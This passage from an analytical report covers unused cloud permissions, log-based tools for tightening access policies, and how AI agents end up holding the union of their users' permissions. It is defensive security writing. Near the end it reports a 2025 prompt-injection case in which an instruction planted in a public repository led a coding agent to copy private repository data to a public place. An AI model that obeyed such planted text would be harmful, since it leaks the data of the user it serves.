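The figures for all 789 applications also leave out excess access to resources, because PrivLess counted operations, such as reading a file, without counting how many files or databases each operation could reach. In 630 of the applications, the policy used a wildcard to specify resources, and in 354 of those it covered every resource in the account. A function that needed to read one file store but had permission to read hundreds would have no excess by this count, although each additional store would count as a separate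 excess permission in this report.

### Microsoft's reports from 2021 to 2024

The best-known figures on unused permissions come from three reports that Microsoft published partly to promote its own permissions-management product. The first was the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. All three cover several cloud platforms, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure.

| Report | Sample | Main finding on use | Inactive workload identities |
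|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 150 organisations | More than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions | More than 40% |
| 2023 | More than 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% of their permissions | More than 80% |
| 2024 | 209 million identities in customers' clouds | Identities used 2% of their permissions | 40% |

Microsoft stated in its 2023 report that the permissions gap had increased since 2021, but the main figures for those two years measure different things. The 2021 figure is the share of identities whose permission use was below a threshold, while the 2023 figure appears to be an average. Both could be true of the same accounts. If 95% of identities used 0.5% of their permissions and the other 5% used 10%, the average would be just under 1%, and more than 90% of identities would have used less than 5% of their permissions.

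Earlier figures suggest that identities already used very few of their permissions in 2021. That April, CloudKnox Security, whose product Microsoft's 2021 report promotes, published results that also covered more than 150 organisations. More than 95% of identities on AWS and more than 90% on Azure used less than 2% of their permissions. On Google Cloud, more than 90% used less than 5%. Microsoft's figure looks like a summary that would hold for every platform, and average use could already have been around 1%.

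One figure supports Microsoft's claim. A graphic in the 2021 report puts unused permissions at 95%, which would mean that use fell from 5% to 1% by 2023. But Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the 95%, which may just restate the 5% threshold. The sample also grew from about 150 organisations to about 500 assessments, so the later report probably includes many organisations that weren't in the earlier one.

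In the next report, however, use was 2% instead of 1%. Both figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the real change could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of five. Deleting inactive accounts could also produce a rise like this. Suppose an organisation has 60 inactive accounts that use none of their permissions and 40 active ones that each use 2.5% of theirs. The average is 1%. If the organisation deletes 50 of the inactive accounts, the average doubles to 2%, although the active accounts have as many excess permissions as before. Microsoft reported that the inactive share of workload identities halved between 2022 and 2023.

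Administrators with unlimited access also affect the average. In both 2023 and 2024, Microsoft reported that more than half of all identities could use every permission on every resource. Such an account started with every permission, so its ratio mainly reflects how many permissions the providers offer and is little evidence of how its permissions grew.

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, found a change in the opposite direction over roughly the same period. Its *2024 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2024) put use at 2% of permissions, down from the 10% it had reported a year earlier, and Sysdig concluded that the problem was getting worse. The two companies' figures offer no good evidence that the gap widened or narrowed, but both show that by 2023 accounts were using only about 2% of their permissions.

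### More recent figures from security companies

Veza, which sells identity security software, reported in its *2026 State of Identity & Access Report* (December 2025) that the average identity had 96,000 entitlements and that 38% of accounts were dormant. The 96,000 figure is nearly twice the 51,000 permissions in Microsoft's 2024 report, so Veza probably counts access to each resource separately. That method fits this report's definition of a permission, but it means the two companies' figures can't be compared.

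Veza's average is probably as lopsided as the one for Lambda applications. Veza found that 0.01% of program accounts controlled 80% of all cloud permissions. In an organisation with 10,000 program accounts, that would be a single account. Veza also found that inactive users held 16.5% of all permissions, so deleting every dormant account would remove an obvious danger but leave most permissions in place.

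Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, reported in *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) that 52% of non-human identities (programs) had critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. The report used data from April to October 2025, and data up to December for its findings about AI.

It isn't clear what the 52% refers to. A Tenable marketing manager told Information Security Buzz that 52% of organisations had non-human identities with such permissions, which is very different from the published claim. An organisation with 10,000 non-human identities would count towards the manager's figure even if only one of them had excessive permissions, whereas the published version implies that thousands do.

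Tenable found that 73% of the AWS roles created for SageMaker, a service for building AI models, were inactive, as were 70% of those created for AI agents run on Bedrock, another AWS service. Inactive roles can keep their permissions. Both services are fairly new, so organisations have accumulated these unused roles quickly. The figures don't show how many permissions the active agents had or needed.

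Sonrai found that 92% of identities with access to sensitive permissions had not used them in 90 days. This is the company's best-known figure, and it dates back to at least May 2024, when Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* (2024) reported it. SC Media's *Lax cloud resource monitoring exposes sensitive data* gives the sample as 25 large enterprises.

The same number now appears in the title of Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, but the original figure was a share of identities, not permissions, and covered only 90 days. The article also applies the 92% to all 11,000 identities in a typical enterprise and concludes that 10,120 of them have privileges they don't use. The original finding covered only identities with sensitive permissions, and Sonrai doesn't state how many there were.

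All these companies benefit when unused permissions look alarming, and their samples consist largely of their own customers. The figures may still be accurate, and the academic study, whose authors had no product to sell, also found large excesses. But the companies publish few details of their methods, and small changes in wording can greatly change what a percentage means.

### Evidence of change over time

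Nearly all of these figures are snapshots, so they don't show whether the number of excess permissions was growing. An account that received a wildcard on its first day and hasn't changed since looks the same in a snapshot as one that gained permissions gradually over ten years. For the Lambda applications, the detailed cases suggest that much of the excess came from broad initial grants, as Wei and colleagues had found for Android apps.

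A few companies have repeated similar measurements in different years. The longest series, in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), tracks access keys, which are long-lasting credentials that let programs log in. Datadog sells monitoring and security software, and its data cover thousands of its customer organisations. Datadog (2023) also measured how many virtual machines had permissions that would give an attacker privileged access or wide access to data, and repeated the measurement in 2024.

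| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| AWS users with keys over three years old | 20% (2023) | 30% (2026) |
| Google Cloud service accounts with keys over three years old | about 17% (2023) | about 29% (2026) |
| Microsoft Entra applications with keys over three years old | about 17% (2024) | about 13% (2026) |
| AWS virtual machines with sensitive permissions | 23% (2023) | 18% (2024) |
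| Google Cloud virtual machines with sensitive permissions | 37% (2023) | 33% (2024) |

The ageing keys on AWS and Google Cloud are the clearest sign that leftovers are building up. However, a key's age shows only how long it has existed, not how many permissions it carries or whether anyone still needs them. The percentages of old keys could also rise while organisations improve their security. Suppose 100 users have keys, 20 of them old, and a firm moves 40 users with newer keys to a safer way of logging in. The proportion of old keys rises from 20% to 33%, although their number hasn't changed. Organisations are making such moves. Datadog found that the share of organisations whose staff reached AWS only through single sign-on, which needs no long-lasting AWS credentials, rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026.

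The figures for virtual machines come closer to measuring excess permissions, and they fell on both platforms between 2023 and 2024. However, Datadog described the permissions slightly differently in each year, and two years are too few to establish a trend. Some of the machines may also have needed the permissions.

Tenable's figures also suggest an improvement. Its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 65% of organisations had unused or outdated keys attached to high-risk identities, and suggested that customers' management of identities "may be improving". TechNadu's sponsored article *Overprivileged Accounts* gives 84% for a similar measure, apparently from an earlier Tenable report. The descriptions don't match exactly, so some of the apparent drop could come from a change in definition.

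Comparisons between reports can be unstable. The share of workload identities that Microsoft found inactive rose from more than 40% in its 2021 report to more than 80% in its 2023 report, then fell back to 40% in the next. Changes in the sample could produce swings of this size, though organisations may also have created and then deleted huge numbers of unused accounts in that time.

Only one of these companies' results follows the same organisations over time. According to Microsoft's 2024 report, customers who had used its permissions-management product since 2022 improved their score on its Permission Creep Index by 21 points. These customers had bought a product designed to lower that score, and Microsoft gives no figures for similar organisations without it. The result suggests that organisations can reduce excess permissions when they work at it, but it doesn't show what happens in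 those that don't.

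## Removing permissions that logs show are unused

Cloud platforms log most of the requests that each account makes, and administrators can use these logs to narrow the account's policy. After a logging period, often 90 days, a program compares the log with the policy to find permissions that no request used. It then proposes a narrower policy that would still have allowed every request in the log. An administrator checks and corrects the proposal, then replaces the old policy with it.

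An administrator needs to check a policy drafted from logs, because it can leave out permissions the account uses and include ones it never had. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that drafts a policy from up to 90 days of CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. The tool doesn't identify individual operations on data, such as reading a file in S3, so the administrator has to add those by hand. CloudTrail doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, which lets an account hand a role to an AWS service, so the draft omits it even if the account uses it every day. The tool also reads requests that AWS refused. If a program once tried to delete a database and AWS blocked it, the draft could include permission to delete it. Accepting a draft without reading it could stop the account's work or widen its access.

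### How IAM-PolicyRefiner generalises from a log

D’Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe a tool built at AWS that can't widen access. Let R be the set of logged requests that the old policy P allowed, and let Granted(P) be all the requests that P allows. The new policy P′ must satisfy

R ⊆ Granted(P′) ⊆ Granted(P).

The old policy meets this condition but removes nothing. A policy that lists only the exact requests in R also meets it, but would fail as soon as somebody created a file with a new name. The tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, searches for a policy between these two. It considers only policies with the same structure as the old one. It may narrow the values in a rule or drop the rule, but may not add a new kind of condition. It then chooses the policy that allows the least.

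In the paper's example, an instructor named Emma gives her teaching assistants a role for downloading students' work and uploading graded copies. She doesn't yet know which folders they will use, so she writes broad rules and holds a rehearsal.

| Purpose | Original rule | Requests in the log | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Any folder | `fall/sub/h1` and `fall/grade/t2` | Folders that begin with `fall/` |
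| Read files | Any operation beginning with "Get", on any file | `GetObject` on three files in `fall/sub/` and `fall/grade/` | `GetObject` on files in `fall/` |
| Write files | Any operation beginning with "Put", on any file | `PutObject` on two files in `fall/grade/` | `PutObject` on files in `fall/grade/` |
| Encrypt and decrypt | Any operation, key and network address | `Encrypt` and `Decrypt`, with one key, from three addresses beginning 10.226 | Those two operations and that key, from addresses beginning 10.226 |

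For file and folder names, the tool keeps the longest prefix that all the logged values share and allows anything after it. The two folders that the assistants listed share only the prefix `fall/`, so the new rule covers every folder that starts with `fall/`. For numerical limits, the tool uses the largest value in the log. If an account may list up to 5,000 files at once but the largest logged request was for 800, the new limit is 800.

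The refined policy resolves one of Emma's two worries. Assistants can no longer overwrite students' submissions, because they can write only to the folder for graded work. But they can still open submissions assigned to other assistants, because they all share one role and its read rule has to cover every file that any of them opened.

The refined policy allows everything in the log and nothing that the old policy did not allow. The guarantee that it is the narrowest such policy has exceptions, such as when two rules overlap. If one rule allows file names that begin with "a" and another allows names that end with "b", a request for the file "ab" fits both. The tool has to assign the request to one of them, so there may be no single narrowest policy. Two of the 11 real roles in the study had overlapping rules. The tool also leaves some parts of a policy unchanged, including conditions that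 depend on the user's name and rules that forbid requests.

### Results on real roles

D'Antoni and colleagues tested the tool on 11 roles from four AWS accounts that their coworkers had volunteered. Each role came with three months of logs from 2023, containing between 65,000 and 322,000 requests. The tool cut the total number of permitted operations across the roles from 1,278 to 67, and cut the largest role from 726 to 20. The average reduction per role was 76%, and the greatest was 99%, for a role that went from 235 operations to 2. The paper gives 50% as the smallest reduction, but one role went from seven operations to four, which is a 43% reduction.

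A refined policy is useful only if it also allows legitimate requests that come later. To test this, the researchers refined each policy using only the first part of its log, then counted how many requests in the whole log the refined policy would allow. For six of the 11 roles, the first 5% of the log was enough to produce a policy that allowed every request. For all 11, the first half was enough.

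For one role, a policy based on the first 10% of its log allowed only 62% of all requests. That 62% includes the 10% the policy was based on, so the policy allowed only 58% of the requests it hadn't seen (52 of the other 90 percentage points). The researchers traced such failures to roles that created resources early in the log and later deleted or replaced them.

These results are encouraging for routine work, but each log covered only three months, so the test couldn't detect a need that arises once a year. The roles also came from development accounts, where wrongly removing a permission may do less damage than in a live service.

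The researchers also tried the reverse approach, starting from the operations an account hasn't used for 180 days and adding a rule to forbid them. At first, the rule forbade everything for all six roles they tested. The unused operations belonged to different AWS services, so their names shared no useful prefix, and the tool generalised until the rule covered every operation. When the researchers had it list exact names instead, the rule removed 57% of operations on average without forbidding any that the account still used. Generalising too far is more disruptive with this approach because it can stop all work, rather than just leaving some excess permissions in place as it does when starting from allowed requests.

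### Adding conditions with Restricter

IAM-PolicyRefiner can narrow only the conditions that a policy already contains. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can add new conditions. It works on Cedar, AWS's language for attribute-based policies.

In their example, a conference divides its papers into areas, such as network security, and assigns each reviewer to one area. The existing policy lets any reviewer read any paper. If the log shows that reviewers read only papers in their own areas, Restricter can add a condition that the reviewer's area must match the paper's.

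Restricter works on one rule at a time. It finds requests that the rule allows but nobody has made, and picks a few of them (three at a time in the tests). A solver then searches a list of possible conditions for one that blocks at least one of those requests and still allows every logged request. Restricter adds that condition to the rule and repeats this until the solver has failed a set number of times. Each step only adds a condition, so the rule can never become broader.

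This can remove some excess permissions that come from pooling as well as from accumulation. Under the old conference policy, each reviewer could read papers that only other reviewers needed. A search for papers that nobody opened would have found nothing to remove, because every paper had a reviewer who needed it. The new condition can separate the reviewers' access under the same rule because the log records who made each request and the conference's data include each reviewer's area.

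Wu and colleagues couldn't easily obtain real policies and logs, so they modelled two systems on Google Classroom and HotCRP, a program for managing conference reviews. They wrote the intended policies, deleted conditions from some of the rules, and generated artificial logs. Restricter restored the intended condition in all three loosened classroom rules, but in only two of the five conference rules. In the other three conference rules, it removed some of the excess permissions and kept most of the intended ones. The paper's introduction says Restricter restored six of the eight rules, but these results add up to five.

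Because the researchers knew the intended policy, they could count both over-grants and under-grants, which D'Antoni and colleagues couldn't do with real logs. However, artificial logs generated to reflect that policy are probably tidier than real ones. Restricter also has trouble with overlapping rules, since tightening one rule doesn't block a request that another still allows. Wu and colleagues intend Restricter to propose changes for an administrator to approve.

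### Trimming and splitting roles at one company

*Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS*, which Moolrajani presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023, describes a clean-up at the company Motive. Motive had grown from 50 engineers who worked on everything to 500 who worked on specific areas, but still used the broad roles from its early days.

Moolrajani's measure takes account of how often people use a permission and how many of them use it. For each permission in a role,

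utilisation = (median days of use ÷ days in the period) × (users who used it ÷ users in the role).

The under-utilised share of a role is 1 minus the average utilisation of its permissions. This measure is stricter than the usual ratio of used to granted permissions, in which a single use in 90 days counts the same as daily use.

Moolrajani reduced a role for quality-assurance staff in three steps.

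| Step | Permissions left |
|---|---|
| Original role | 763 |
| Remove permissions for types of resource that nobody used | 618 |
| Remove other unused permissions | 476 |
| Remove rarely used permissions | 286 |

The first two steps address accumulated permissions. The third step removed 190 permissions that somebody had used. Moolrajani justified this by explaining that people request a permission for a one-off task, and then everyone with the role keeps it. If the task is over, the permission is also accumulated excess, but the log can't show whether the task is over.

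The cut-off for this step was an under-utilised share above 0.90, meaning utilisation below 0.10. In a role with 29 users, a permission that two people use every day has a utilisation of 2/29, or about 0.07. A program that applied the cut-off to each permission would remove this permission and stop those two people's daily work. It would also remove a permission that all 29 people use once a month.

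Giving a small group its own role avoids the first of these mistakes. Motive's role for platform administrators had 29 users with 75 permissions each. Moolrajani created a separate role for database administrators with 18 permissions, and the number of permissions per user fell from 75 to 32. Splitting the role addresses pooling because it can reduce what each person holds even if each of the 75 permissions is still used by someone. Some of the 75 may have been unused, in which case part of the drop came from removing accumulated permissions.

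To keep permissions from building up again, a program generates new policies every week from the previous 90 days of use, with the same cut-off of 0.90. This removes leftover permissions, but people still have to decide when a team's work has changed enough to need a new role. Moolrajani doesn't report how often staff lost permissions they needed.

### Choosing the window

A longer window is more likely to keep permissions that are needed only rarely, but it also keeps leftovers for longer, as with roles mined from logs. Suppose five permissions fall out of use every quarter, as in the earlier model of reviews, and a program removes each one after it has gone unused for the whole window. The average number of leftovers is the rate at which they appear multiplied by the length of the window. This gives about 5 leftovers with a 90-day window, 10 with 180 days and 20 with a year. Even 20 is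 well below the 50 that accumulate when each quarterly review removes only a tenth of the unused permissions.

Suppose an accountant uses a permission on one fixed day each year, to close the company's books. A 90-day log omits that day about 75% of the time. A program that checks the log every week and removes permissions that look unused is therefore certain to remove this one eventually.

Permissions that people need at irregular times are harder to protect from mistaken removal. If uses occur independently, at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that a window of W days contains none is e^(−λW). The table shows the chance that a single check finds no use of a permission that people still need.

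| Average uses per year | 90-day window | 180-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 12 | 5% | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

If people need a permission once a year on average, there is a 37% chance that even a full year's log will show no use of it. Restoring a system after a failure is rare but urgent, so a log is a poor guide to whether an account should be able to do it.

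Misuse causes the opposite error, and a longer window makes it last longer. If an attacker uses a stolen account to copy the customer database, the permission to read that database looks necessary for the next 90 days, or for a year if the window is that long. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, reasoning that developers often run an application privately before releasing it. That is plausible for Emma's rehearsal, but less so for an account in service for months.

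Wu and colleagues suggest letting the tightened policy deny some of the logged requests. Moolrajani's cut-off has a similar effect, because it ignores rare use. But a theft and an annual audit that each happen once can look the same in a log, so any rule that discards one because it is rare will also discard the other. To tell them apart, somebody has to know what the request was for.

### Cloud providers' tools in 2026

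AWS now offers most of this procedure as a standard service. AWS (2024) added recommended replacement policies to IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for finding unused access. In May 2026, it added the same kind of findings and recommendations to Security Hub, which shows customers their security problems in one place (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the service automatically creates an analyzer at no additional cost, rechecks its findings every 24 hours and always covers the past 90 days. Customers who set up their own analyzer can choose a different period.

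Security Hub recommends a narrower policy, but the customer still has to adopt it. It closes a finding automatically when the account uses the permission again. This is convenient if the account turns out to need the permission, but if an attacker uses it, the warning that the account didn't need it disappears.

Microsoft has withdrawn the Permission Creep Index that it used in its earlier reports. Dadzie (2025), a Microsoft vice president, wrote in *Important change announcement* that the product behind the index would be retired, but that the index would remain available in Defender for Cloud, a broader security product. Support for the retired product ended on November 1, 2025. On February 2, 2026, Microsoft also deprecated the index in Defender for Cloud and removed it from that product's recommendations (Microsoft, 2026).

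Defender for Cloud now identifies inactive accounts by looking for role assignments that have gone unused for 90 days, instead of a lack of sign-ins for 45 days. It doesn't mark accounts less than 90 days old as inactive, so new accounts aren't flagged just for having a short history. However, this means the check never covers an account that exists only for a two-month project. On AWS, it also excludes the identities of serverless programs, such as the Lambda functions that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied.

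### What the log of a shared account can justify

Removing unused permissions from a shared account, like mining roles from its log, leaves the excess from pooling in place. The tightened policy has to include all of H, the permissions used during the window, so while task t is running, the account still holds at least the excess permissions H − N(t). Collecting more data can't reduce this excess, because each new request either leaves H unchanged or makes it larger.

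Restricter can tell reviewers apart because its conditions can refer to facts about each reviewer and paper. It couldn't tell the software firm's three tasks apart this way if all the agent's requests came from one account with the same attributes. A request to write code would look the same whether the agent was repairing a build or had been tricked into writing code while summarising issues. When a policy can't tell requests apart, tightening it must leave every permission that any of them needs.

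To get below that limit, an organisation has to separate the tasks before it trims their permissions, for example by giving each task its own account. AWS has previewed separate identities for individual AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, but an agent that does many tasks under its own identity still produces a log that mixes those tasks.

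Splitting a shared account also leaves less evidence about which permissions each new account needs. Suppose ten people share an account, and each needs a certain permission about once a year, at irregular times. The shared account then uses the permission about ten times a year, and the chance that a 90-day log shows no use is 8%. If each person gets a separate account, that chance rises to 78% for each account, and the first clean-up would remove the permission from about eight of the ten people. An organisation that splits its accounts therefore needs logs that cover a longer period, or a quick way for people to get a permission back.

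## When an agent holds the union of its users' permissions

An agent that serves many users can act through its own standing account, the requester's account, or both. If it uses only its own, that account must have every permission that any supported task needs, for any user. If it uses only the requester's, it doesn't combine different users' permissions, but it gets everything that user may do, including permissions left over from old jobs. If it uses both, it may do only what both accounts allow. This stops one user from reaching another's data through the agent's permissions, although the agent can still have more permissions than the task needs.

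Suppose a company's agent serves Priya, who works in payroll, and Tom, an engineer. Priya can read the staff handbook, read salaries, change salaries and approve suppliers, though the last permission is left over from an earlier job. Tom can read the handbook, read code and write code, but he can't read salaries. The agent answers questions about the handbook for anyone, writes salary reports for Priya and fixes code for Tom. Together, these tasks need four permissions: to read the handbook, read salaries, read code and write code.

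Priya and Tom each ask the agent how many days of holiday they get. The agent only needs to read the handbook to answer. The table shows how many permissions it has while it does so.

| Arrangement | Priya's question | Tom's question | Could Tom's request reach salaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Requester's credentials | 4 | 3 | No |
| Only what both may do | 2 | 3 | No |
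| What the question needs | 1 | 1 | No |

When the agent uses its own account, the salary database applies the same permissions whoever is asking. If Tom asks what Priya earns, the database lets the agent read the answer, and only the agent or the software around it can withhold it from Tom. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents such permissions as a graph. An arrow runs from user A to A's calendar but not to user B's, and the agent has separate arrows. Removing one of Tom's arrows doesn't change the agent's.

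If the agent uses the requester's credentials, the database refuses Tom's request. But when the agent works for Priya, her credentials let it change salaries and approve suppliers, which none of its tasks require. The agent also inherits any mistakes in its users' accounts. If Tom had once worked in payroll and nobody had removed his access to salaries, the agent could read salaries for him.

In the third arrangement, the agent gets A ∩ P(u), where A is the set of permissions its own account holds and P(u) is the set that user u holds. When it works for Priya, it can read the handbook and salaries, so it loses both of her surplus permissions. When it works for Tom, it can read the handbook and read and write code, so it can still change the company's code while it answers a question about holidays.

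The standing account needs all the permissions that the agent's tasks require, which can be fewer than the union of its users' permissions. Here the account holds four permissions, while Priya and Tom together hold six. It would need all six if the company wanted the agent to do anything for Priya or Tom that they could do themselves. As an agent becomes more general, the permissions it needs get closer to the union of its users' permissions.

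### How fast the union grows

As an illustration, suppose there are 100 permissions and each task needs each one with an independent probability of 0.05. One task needs five permissions on average. The chance that none of n tasks needs a particular permission is 0.95ⁿ, so the expected size of the union is

100(1 − 0.95ⁿ).

Real tasks overlap more than this because some permissions are useful for almost every task. In the last column of the table, the average is still five permissions per task, but four permissions are common (probability 0.8 each) and the other 96 are rare (probability 0.01875 each).

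| Number of tasks | Expected union, all permissions equally likely | Expected union, four common permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 40 | 21 |
| 20 | 64 | 34 |
| 50 | 92 | 63 |

In the first case, an agent that supports 50 tasks holds about 92 permissions, of which an average task needs five. Overlap slows the growth because a permission enters the union only once, however many tasks need it. If the average number of permissions per task stays the same, making some permissions more commonly needed than others never increases the expected size of the union. Repeating a task adds no permissions, so 50 requests of only five kinds produce the union for five tasks, which is about 23 permissions in the first case.

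Users' permissions don't overlap for personal data, because each employee's mailbox requires its own permission. If 200 employees ask an agent to sort their mail, each request needs access to one mailbox, but a standing account needs access to all 200. Every new employee adds another, so the union never levels off. These are also the permissions an organisation most needs to keep separate.

### The confused deputy

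An agent that reads salaries for Tom through its own account is a confused deputy. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines this formally. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a permission p such that:

1. U does not hold p.
2. D holds p.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises p.

The name comes from a story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. About eleven years earlier, Hardy's employer, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. These computers had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used. It kept these statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there.

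The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system allowed the overwrite and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy found no satisfactory check to add to the compiler. If it blocked debugging output to its entire directory, it would also block people with legitimate access to files there. If it blocked output only to the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its authors wrote it, but became wrong when the company gave the compiler access to the directory.

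The company then added a way for a program to state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Users can pass on only the capabilities they have, so a user without access to the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

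Agents usually work in the way that caused the trouble at Tymshare. The user names a resource in ordinary language, and the agent reaches it with a credential it already has.

Taken literally, Gallo's four conditions also cover the compiler's normal work. Users could not write to the statistics file themselves, but running the compiler caused it to write there, as the company intended. Gallo avoids this problem by counting operations that people are entitled to cause indirectly among their permissions. Tymshare's users were entitled to cause new entries in the statistics file but not the loss of the billing file. The definition therefore works only if somebody has decided what each person may cause through other programs, and few access lists record this.

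### What one user's credentials still allow

Using the requester's own credentials prevents a confused deputy between two users, but it doesn't protect the requester from instructions hidden in what the agent reads. The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe uses a single user's token. If that user can reach 25 repositories and each of the assistant's 40 or so tools works in all of them, there are about 1,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the summary of open issues needs two.

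Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report of an attack that exploited this kind of access. Somebody put a malicious instruction in a public repository. The agent read it while working and followed it, copying information from the user's private repositories to a public place. The service allowed every step because the user had permission to take it.

This case meets Gallo's conditions if U is the attacker and the hidden instruction counts as the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in material an agent will read, as a variant of the confused deputy. The intersection rule compares the agent's permissions with those of the user it is serving. That user was authorised, so the rule wouldn't have stopped the attack if the agent's own account also covered those repositories. A token that could read only the one public repository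 would have stopped it.

The leak required access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. An administrator who checks these separately may find a good reason for each. Microsoft gives a similar warning about agents connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

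### What the intersection rule costs

Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may request something the agent's operator prohibits, and that an operator may give the agent tools that a particular user isn't authorised to use. The intersection rule covers both cases by limiting the agent to permissions that the user and the operator both have, which is why it excluded Priya's right to approve suppliers.

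But the intersection rule can block legitimate requests. Suppose the company lets all staff know its median salary but not anyone's individual pay. If Tom asks the agent for the median, the agent can't calculate it, because Tom isn't allowed to read the individual salaries. The company could build a separate tool that returns only the median and give Tom permission to use it. That permission is the kind of indirect entitlement that Gallo's definition requires, and somebody has to create one for each such case.

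Some tasks also have no requester. When the agent checks the company's spending every night, it has no user's permissions to intersect with its own. The company could name an employee as the task's owner, but then the agent would depend on that employee's account and might stop working when the employee leaves. Or the company could give the agent standing permissions for its scheduled work, but then the agent would again hold the union of the permissions those tasks need.

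When one agent passes work to another, it has to pass on the requester's identity too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the intersection rule to the whole chain, so the last agent may use only permissions that the requester and every earlier agent also have. Suppose Tom asks a planning agent for help, and the planner passes part of the work to a second agent that can read the handbook and salaries. Tom can't read salaries, so for this request the second agent may read only the handbook. If the request had come from Priya, who can read both, and the planner could also read both, the second agent could too.

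Tallam argues that existing policy engines, the programs that decide whether to allow a request, can't enforce this because they typically reduce the chain to its most recent member. An engine that checks only the second agent would let it read salaries on Tom's behalf as well as Priya's. Gallo's *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) makes the same point about credentials. An agent may present the same token in two requests and be entitled to write in only one of them, so the system must also identify which request led to the action.

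In Gallo's model, each step can keep or reduce the authority it receives, but never increase it:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the set of permissions available at step i. A permission absent at the start can therefore never appear later, which rules out the confused deputy. But a permission that one step drops can't return either. If the planner gives the second agent permission to read code, and the second agent discovers that the fault requires a change, it can't acquire permission to write. The planner has to delegate the work again with more authority.

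The guarantee also depends on how systems translate each other's permissions. One system might describe access as "payroll viewer", while another lists the tables an account can read. If somebody maps "payroll viewer" to too many tables, the agent will see data it shouldn't, even if every step follows the rule.

### Delegation standards and agent frameworks

Existing standards cover parts of this. OAuth Token Exchange lets a service swap one access token for another that records whom the holder is acting for. Macaroons and Biscuit are types of token whose permissions any holder can narrow but nobody can widen. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares nine standards and token types with eight requirements, such as tracing each action to a permission that a human granted and letting each step only reduce authority. None met all eight. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI,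 which sells a product that fills such gaps.

They also examined the defaults of four widely used agent systems. They ran a test scenario in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the 2026-07-28 version of the authorisation rules for MCP, the protocol that connects many agents to their tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen didn't limit what a hijacked agent could do with its tools, and left this to developers. MCP supports short-lived tokens and requires each token to name the server it is for, so a token for one server won't work on another. However, it doesn't require an agent to reduce its authority when it delegates to another agent, or to record the chain of delegation.

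Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each delegation. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent with the original broad token could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment, while one with a token from the broker could reach an average of 1.5. The difference is mostly due to the design, because the simulation specified what each sub-agent was supposed to do and the broker permitted only that. The result shows that a system can enforce narrow permissions, but not how to choose them for a real task.

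Checking permissions takes very little computing time. The broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop, and Tallam also reports decisions within a few millionths of a second. A language model takes hundreds of thousands of times longer to respond. It is harder to get every system in the chain to accept and check the requester's identity. Many older systems can identify only the account that connects to them, so the agent still needs a standing account for those.

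### Official guidance in 2026

Official guidance has concentrated on making agents identifiable. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's central premise is that organisations should treat agents as identifiable entities, because agents could otherwise become powerful actors on a company's network with unclear accountability.

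Microsoft's more detailed guidance, from July 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and designing roles around tasks instead of teams. The identity should stay the same over time, but extra permissions should expire when the work that needs them ends. Logs should record both the agent and the user it acted for.

A dedicated identity makes it easier to find out what an agent did and to shut it down. It doesn't prevent a confused deputy, because an agent with its own identity and a broad role is the standing account from the first arrangement. Logging Tom's name helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't stop the agent from reading salaries for him. To prevent that, the salary database has to check Tom's permissions, or the agent has to use a credential that carries his limits. Microsoft advises that tools recheck permissions on every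 call instead of trusting the calling agent.

Microsoft also reports that teams often can't say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. In a common pattern it describes, a team first gives an agent a broad read-only role. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it intended because redesigning the role would take longer. This is privilege creep, and it happens in agents' accounts for the same reasons as in employees' accounts.

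### Information outlives the permission to read it

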